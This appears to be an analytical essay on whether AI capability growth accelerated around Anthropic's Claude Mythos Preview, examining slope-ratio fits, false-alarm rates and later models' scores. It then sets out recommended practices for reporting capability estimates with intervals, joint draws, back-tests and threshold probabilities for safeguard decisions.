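One of the risk thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI systems speeding up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It introduced a measure of this, using its own version of the ECI, when it published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

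Anthropic plotted its frontier models against time, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted one line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. It ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 when Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

The lowest ratio came from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. The period after that break covers only the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so small changes in the newest score have a large effect on the ratio. A model exactly on the old trend that scored 2 points too high would have shown a ratio of about 1.8. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.1.

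Adding one or two models to the late segment makes the ratio much more reliable. The table assumes steady growth of 15.5 points a year, a new frontier model every two and a half months, and independent errors. It counts the model at the breakpoint and treats the earlier slope as exact.

| Models in the late segment | Standard error of the ratio, 2-point errors | Chance of a ratio above 2 | Standard error of the ratio, 3-point errors | Chance of a ratio above 2 |
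|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 13% | 1.3 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1% | 0.66 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.28 | Under 0.1% | 0.42 | 1% |

The ratio of 1.86 is better supported than the ratio of 4.3 because it uses one more model, but both depend on Mythos Preview's own score. Anthropic acknowledged that the trend line had few points, but argued that progress had been steady enough to detect a meaningful departure.

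Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to confirm that the ratio was relatively stable. It then ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the whole index as of each earlier release date with only the data available at the time, to learn whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This could easily happen, because overestimating the difficulty of new benchmarks inflates the capability estimates of the first models to do well on them. Anthropic describes the walk-forward analysis but doesn't publish its result, so outsiders can't tell how unusual Mythos Preview was by this test.

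The company concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, though the error bars were large and the result depended on the choice of benchmarks. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

Whether AI assistance had caused the bend was a separate question, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it had not:

- The staff responsible for the advances it could identify said that earlier models had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public.
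- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any acceleration would be due to earlier models.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own looked smaller when the company followed them up.

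None of this evidence helps determine whether the bend is real. A larger model or a human discovery could move the trend just as well as AI assistance.

### How often the method raises a false alarm

Anthropic's fit resembles one that Ho and colleagues had tested on simulated data. They generated model capabilities that rose steadily and, in some simulations, suddenly began to grow faster. The example settings include 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of them. The program estimated the capabilities from the resulting scores alone, then fitted a two-piece line through the frontier models, estimating the breakpoint from the data. It flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a set threshold.

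With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

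The method also raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real acceleration has begun, and the method never misses one. After an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration is then 23% at the average false alarm rate, 44% at the lowest rate and 17% at the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and they suggest that better methods from time-series statistics could reduce false alarms.

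These rates don't transfer directly to Anthropic's case. The simulated data had about five new models a month, whereas Anthropic had one frontier model in the two months after Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues also used a program that searched for the breakpoint, which makes a high ratio more likely to arise by chance. Anthropic set its three breakpoints by rule and published the full range of results.

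When applied to real scores, the method found a break in April 2024 (March in the chart's caption). Frontier growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just short of the threshold of 2 for an alarm. The evidence for this break is stronger than it was for Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the line after the break covers more than a year of models. Ho and colleagues also cite METR's finding that the doubling time for horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a ratio of 1.75. The two results support each other but aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in both.

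### What later models showed

A jump can mean that progress has become faster or that one model has moved ahead while the pace stays the same. The two-piece fit can't distinguish these possibilities when the jump comes in the last model. Scores from later models can show which is right, because they get further from the old line if progress has become faster and run parallel to it if the pace is the same.

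Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line fitted to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. It placed Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, 1.0 point above the same line. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. An outside commentator, reading the original chart by eye, had estimated that Mythos Preview gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 in two months, which would previously have taken about six months.

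In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took Opus 4.7's result as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Opus 4.8 also fell on the old trend line. Neither model changed the published slope ratio, because the ratio uses only frontier models and both scored below Mythos Preview. The frontier-only rule keeps weaker models from lowering the trend line, but here it also excluded the first new evidence about the pace of progress.

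A jump can also be larger in one field than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, most of which test whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but if their errors were independent, there would be about an 89% chance that Mythos Preview was further ahead.

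Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to some evaluators having tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks used in the comparison were also nearly saturated, which hid the gap until harder ones appeared.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, 63 days after Mythos Preview, provided the better test of whether the acceleration was continuing. Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 161.3, with an interval of 157.3 to 165.4. The best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 on the updated index, with an interval of 156.2 to 162.8. The table compares this gain with the gains that different growth rates would have produced.

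| Rate of growth after Mythos Preview | Gain expected in 63 days |
|---|---|
| Old trend, 13.6 points a year | 2.3 points |
| Slope after a break at Opus 4.5, 28.8 points a year | 5.0 points |
| Slope after a break at Opus 4.6, 67.4 points a year | 11.6 points |
| Measured gain | 2.4 points |

The measured gain matches the old trend almost exactly. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards once and that progress had continued at the earlier rate. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

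The estimate of the gain is less precise than the match suggests. Anthropic's resampled intervals are probably about half as long as they should be. If we correct for that and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The steepest slope then looks very unlikely, but a slope of 28.8 points a year is only about one standard error away. The comparison also uses the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview, which may make the gain look slightly too small.

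Claude Opus 5, released in July, fits a single shift less well. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, so it would not count as a frontier model either. But it scored only 0.9 points below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's public index. If the Opus models had stayed on their old trend line, the gap should have been about 4 points, assuming a point means roughly the same on both indices. The intervals for the two models are about 6 points wide, so this is weak evidence that the Opus models had also begun to improve faster.

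The frontier of the public index, which includes other companies' models, shows no similar bend. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June 2026 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by about 15 points a year both before and after Fable 5.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This may partly reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year of otherwise unchanged growth makes a line fitted to that year about 1.6 times as steep. The estimate of 1.9 therefore suggests some acceleration beyond the jump, but 1.6 is still within METR's interval, near the lower end of 1.5, so the jump alone could explain the change.

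## What a report of such an estimate should contain

Readers could weigh METR's figure of 1.9 against a single jump at Mythos Preview only because METR published an interval with the figure and Anthropic published scores for the individual models. Many single-model estimates circulate without either. A reader needs the items below to use an estimate without going back to its publisher.

### The quantity and the data behind it

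An analyst should begin by stating what the number estimates, because readers will otherwise assume it measures what they want to know. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon by averaging a model's chance of success over a given population of tasks. A different population has a different true value, and running more tasks does not remove that difference. The analyst should also state whether the number comes from the model's own results or from a trend.

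*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always answers 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 60 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and claims about capability almost always concern generalized accuracy.

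A report should list the models, benchmarks and dates in the fit so that readers don't compare values from different fits. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on Epoch AI's index in summer 2026 but 155.5 on Anthropic's version when the model came out. The difference equals nearly two months of progress at the usual rate.

Alongside the data, the report should state the harness, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring cheating, because readers cannot correct for test conditions that were not recorded. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had restricted models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once), even models able to handle a million. It reran the affected tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,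 Evaluation and Science, recommends identical scoring for every model. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. The guidance allows different prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do, provided evaluators record every change and its effect.

### The interval and what it leaves out

A report should state the kind and level of its interval so that readers don't mistake a 95% range of refits for a 90% credible interval. It should also preserve the interval's shape. A conference paper checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against symmetrical error bars that extend to impossible values. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, and rewriting it as "12 ± 30 hours" would allow negative time horizons.

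The number of decimal places in an estimate should reflect the width of its uncertainty interval. Epoch AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 162.48, with a standard error of about 2 points. Rounding the score to a whole number would increase that error by only about 1%.

The report should also state what the analyst resampled and what stayed fixed, because readers can't tell from an interval alone which sources of error it includes. A table in METR's March 2026 research note is a good example. It lists each source of uncertainty, gives the rough size of its effect and marks the one that the published intervals already cover.

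The total number of tests is a poor guide to how precisely they place a strong model, because results near the top carry so little information. An effective number is more useful. If benchmarks have equal slopes and equal noise, the error formula for the ECI implies that a benchmark with an expected score of μ provides

4μ(1 − μ)

times as much information as one with an expected score of 50%. Suppose a model has 20 benchmark scores, with 3 at 50%, 5 at 90% and 12 at 99%. The sum is 3 + 1.8 + 0.5, so the 20 benchmarks are worth about 5.

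A report should give the number of questions and the number of attempts at each question separately. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems on which some of the models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at word problems about simple tables, but some of those problems were much harder than others. The problems that asked whether an argument was valid were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered them less consistently. Extra attempts would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the argument problems, and extra questions would reduce it more for the table problems.

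A report should include the results of other reasonable fits, to show how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. Outside analysts sometimes publish these alternatives. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a rebuilt index that leaves out benchmarks people find easy, such as ARC-AGI, and plots its 90% intervals beside Epoch AI's published values. Before the new model's results arrive, an analyst who reports several fits should say which one will provide the headline estimate, so that nobody can pick the most striking figure afterwards.

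When a benchmark lacks tasks hard enough to measure a model's full capability, the report should give a lower bound and its confidence level. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is also a one-sided 97.5% lower bound, so METR's results for Mythos Preview support a time horizon of more than 8.5 hours at 97.5% confidence. They support the published "at least 16 hours" far less strongly.

If a report infers one model's capability from a trend, it should also give a prediction interval, because the interval for the trend line leaves out how far individual models scatter around it. A report that compares two models should give an interval for the difference between them.

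### Publishing the joint draws

A publisher cannot foresee every comparison readers will want, but it can release the full table of refits or Bayesian draws, with one row per refit or draw and one column per model. Five invented draws show why the rows are worth keeping.

| Draw | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 157 | 1 |
| 2 | 163 | 161 | 2 |
| 3 | 160 | 159 | 1 |
| 4 | 165 | 163 | 2 |
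| 5 | 161 | 160 | 1 |

Model A's estimate ranges from 158 to 165 and model B's from 157 to 163, so the intervals mostly overlap. But A is ahead in every draw, by at most 2 points, and separate intervals don't show this.

Epoch AI's main fit normally produces 4,000 draws, which for 200 models makes 800,000 numbers, a file of a few megabytes. If the file were published, a reader could find the probability that one model is the best of a group, or fit a trend line to each draw and see how much the slope varies. A table of covariances for every pair of models would need only 20,100 numbers. It is enough to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two models when the errors are roughly bell-shaped, but it doesn't show the asymmetry that strong models' intervals often have.

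Releasing METR's refits would not be enough to estimate the error of the difference between two models accurately, because METR runs its bootstrap independently for each model. Each refit for one model uses a different sample of tasks from the corresponding refit for another, so subtracting them treats the two models' errors as unrelated and usually overstates the error of the difference. Using the same redrawn tasks for every model in each round would solve this with almost no extra work. Nguyen and Fithian worked from METR's public data, which record whether each attempt passed or failed, so an outsider could already run this paired bootstrap.

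### Back-testing

Back-testing shows whether past intervals would have worked. The analyst picks a past release date, deletes every later score, refits everything and gives a 90% range for the next model. The analyst then checks whether that model's actual score fell inside the range, and repeats the process for the following release. The deleted scores must include later ones for older models. Newer benchmarks help to estimate those models' capabilities, so keeping them would make the old data look better than they were.

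Epoch AI's summer 2026 table allows an approximate version for frontier models since OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. For each row below, a straight line is fitted to all the earlier frontier models in that series, and the formula for a new model gives the range at the next release date.

| Next frontier model | Predicted score | 90% range | Score | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.5 | 146.5–154.5 | 150.0 | Yes |
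| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 149.5–155.8 | 150.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 149.9–156.3 | 153.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 151.2–156.6 | 155.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–158.8 | 156.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.2 | 154.9–159.5 | 158.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 157.1–161.7 | 161.7 | No, by 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.8 | 159.3–164.3 | 162.5 | Yes |

Seven of the eight scores fell inside the 90% ranges, about as many as expected. A line through all thirteen models in the series gives 165.3 for the start of September 2026, with a range of 162.9 to 167.7. GPT-6 Astra came out then and scored 166.

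This version is easier than a real back-test. Every score in it comes from the summer 2026 fit, but the scores available at each date were noisier and sometimes differed by several points. It also assumes that each new model would set a record.

Eight releases are too few to establish whether 90% ranges are reliable. Ranges that contain only 70% of results in the long run would still contain at least seven out of eight about a quarter of the time. With 30 releases, an analyst could treat 23 or fewer results inside the ranges as a failure. Ranges with 90% coverage would fail that test 3% of the time, and ranges with 70% coverage would fail it 84% of the time.

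A report is more useful if it records where each score fell within its range, as well as whether it was inside. From GPT-5.2 Pro onwards, four of the five models scored above the prediction and the other matched it. If that continued, it would mean the line had become too shallow, even if every model stayed inside its range.

A publisher can also check whether a model's first interval contains its later estimate, made once harder benchmarks are available. The two estimates share much of their data, so a 90% interval should contain the later estimate more than 90% of the time. This check requires only a dated copy of every published table.

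### What existing guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers objectives and the choice of benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. In statistical guidance published three weeks later, NIST covers two of the items above in more detail. It recommends that evaluators name the quantity they are estimating, choose an interval that suits it, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose the model's assumptions.

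The conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* covers the interval most directly. Researchers who follow it state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether these show a standard deviation or a standard error.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document and justify their modelling decisions. One of their examples shows why the choice of score needs explaining. In an item-response fit, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability scores if they make mistakes on different questions, which would confuse a reader who assumed the score was an average.

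The practices set out by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cover a benchmark's difficulty range, saturation, number of questions and test protocol. They don't cover the interpretation of results or agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to work through long tasks such as METR's. The Network notes that many of the practices still apply to agentic evaluations.

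All of this guidance is for results on particular benchmarks. It mostly does not cover problems that arise when one fit includes many models and release dates, such as prediction intervals around a trend or joint draws.

### Current practice

The table compares METR's March 2026 research note, Epoch AI's methodology page and summer 2026 scores, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. The entry on METR's lower bound comes from METR's May 2026 estimate.

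| | METR | Epoch AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Human task length at a stated chance of success | General capability relative to two fixed models | General capability on mostly internal benchmarks |
| Interval | 95%, bootstrap | 90%, credible | 95%, from 100 refits |
| What varies | Task families, tasks and attempts | Every capability, difficulty, slope and noise level | A random 80% of benchmarks |
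| Tests near the model's level | About 230 tasks in all, none over 30 hours | At least four scores between 10% and 90% | Chart of benchmark difficulties, with few at the model's level |
| Other fits | Eleven alternative curves | None on the methodology page | Groups of benchmarks and models removed, no figures given |
| Check on unseen data | Predictions for left-out task families | None on the methodology page | Refits at each past release date, no results given |
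| Where tests run out | "At least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview | Score and interval as usual | Score and interval, with a warning |
| Means of comparing models | Separate refits, public data | Joint fit, public code | Joint refits, mostly internal data |

METR has published the most about how its results depend on the analyst's choices. Epoch AI fully specifies its fit, including the priors, so anyone can run it with different assumptions. Of the three, only Anthropic's documents describe refitting at past release dates, but they omit the results. Anthropic could publish these without revealing any internal benchmark.

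### One claim, rewritten

Epoch AI's summer table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48 and labels it state of the art. The score has an interval but the label has none, and it depends on a lead of 0.77 points over GPT-5.5 Pro. A bare version of the claim would be "Claude Fable 5 is the state of the art, at 162.48". A full statement could read:

> Claude Fable 5 scores about 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on its own benchmark results as of summer 2026, with a 90% credible interval of 159 to 166. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The interval accounts for noise in the scores and uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulty, but not for the choice of benchmarks or test settings. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and there is a 60% to 75% probability that it is the more capable of the two on this scale.

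The last figure is a range because the table doesn't show how closely the two models' errors are related. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability is 61% when they are independent and 74% when their correlation is 0.8. Joint draws would replace the range with a single number. Epoch AI could also add the effective number of benchmarks behind the score.

### Short headlines and threshold decisions

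Few people will read even four sentences, and a reporting standard with this many items could easily produce forty. The full statement can sit one click away if the headline contains the parts that most change how people read the number. Those are the value, the range with its level, and whether the estimate comes from the model's own results or from a trend:

- Claude Fable 5: ECI 162 (159–166, 90%), own results
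- GPT-6 Astra, before testing: ECI 165 (163–168, 90%), trend
- Claude Mythos Preview: time horizon over 8.5 hours (97.5%), own results, tests too short for an upper limit

Where there is room for only one figure, "159 to 166" is a better choice than "162.48".

Decision-makers don't have to wait when an interval is wide, because they can convert it into the probability that a model exceeds a threshold. For example, a company's policy might require extra safeguards for any model with a true ECI above 160. The table uses scores and intervals from Epoch AI and assumes bell-shaped errors. The last column shows the probability if the real standard error is 1.5 times what the interval implies.

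| Model | Score | Chance of being above 160 | Chance with 1.5 times the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 4% | 11% |

A rule based on the point estimate would add safeguards to the top two models and treat the other two alike. The probabilities separate them. How high a probability should trigger action depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the cost of adding safeguards to a model that is below the threshold, M the cost of leaving them off one that is above it, and p the probability that the model is above it. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and leaving them off has an expected cost of p × M. Safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

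p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. When the error is bell-shaped, this cutoff gives the same decision as the point estimate, so deciding by the point estimate amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the cutoff falls to 10%, and GPT-5.5 gets the safeguards.

Claude Opus 4.8 gets them only if the published interval is too short. Understating the error lowers the estimated chance that any model scoring below the threshold exceeds it, which tends to favour inaction when caution about a dangerous capability matters. Publishers who know that their intervals leave out some of the error should widen them before anyone uses them this way.

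Time horizons need the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, with separate errors above and below the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours imply about an 8% chance of a horizon longer than a 40-hour working week. This calculation treats METR's bootstrap confidence interval as if it gave probabilities for the horizon, which is reasonable only when the analyst has no strong prior belief about the model.

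The probability also helps show whether to wait for more tests. New results can move it in either direction, but if it is well founded, the average of its possible later values equals its current value. A probability that is 90% now therefore has at most a one-in-nine chance of later falling below 10%. If the cutoff for safeguards is 10%, further testing of Claude Fable 5 would be unlikely to change the decision, and the company could add them at once. For GPT-5.5, at 19%, a few more hard benchmarks might well change the decision. The company could add the safeguards provisionally and remove them if the probability fell below 10%.
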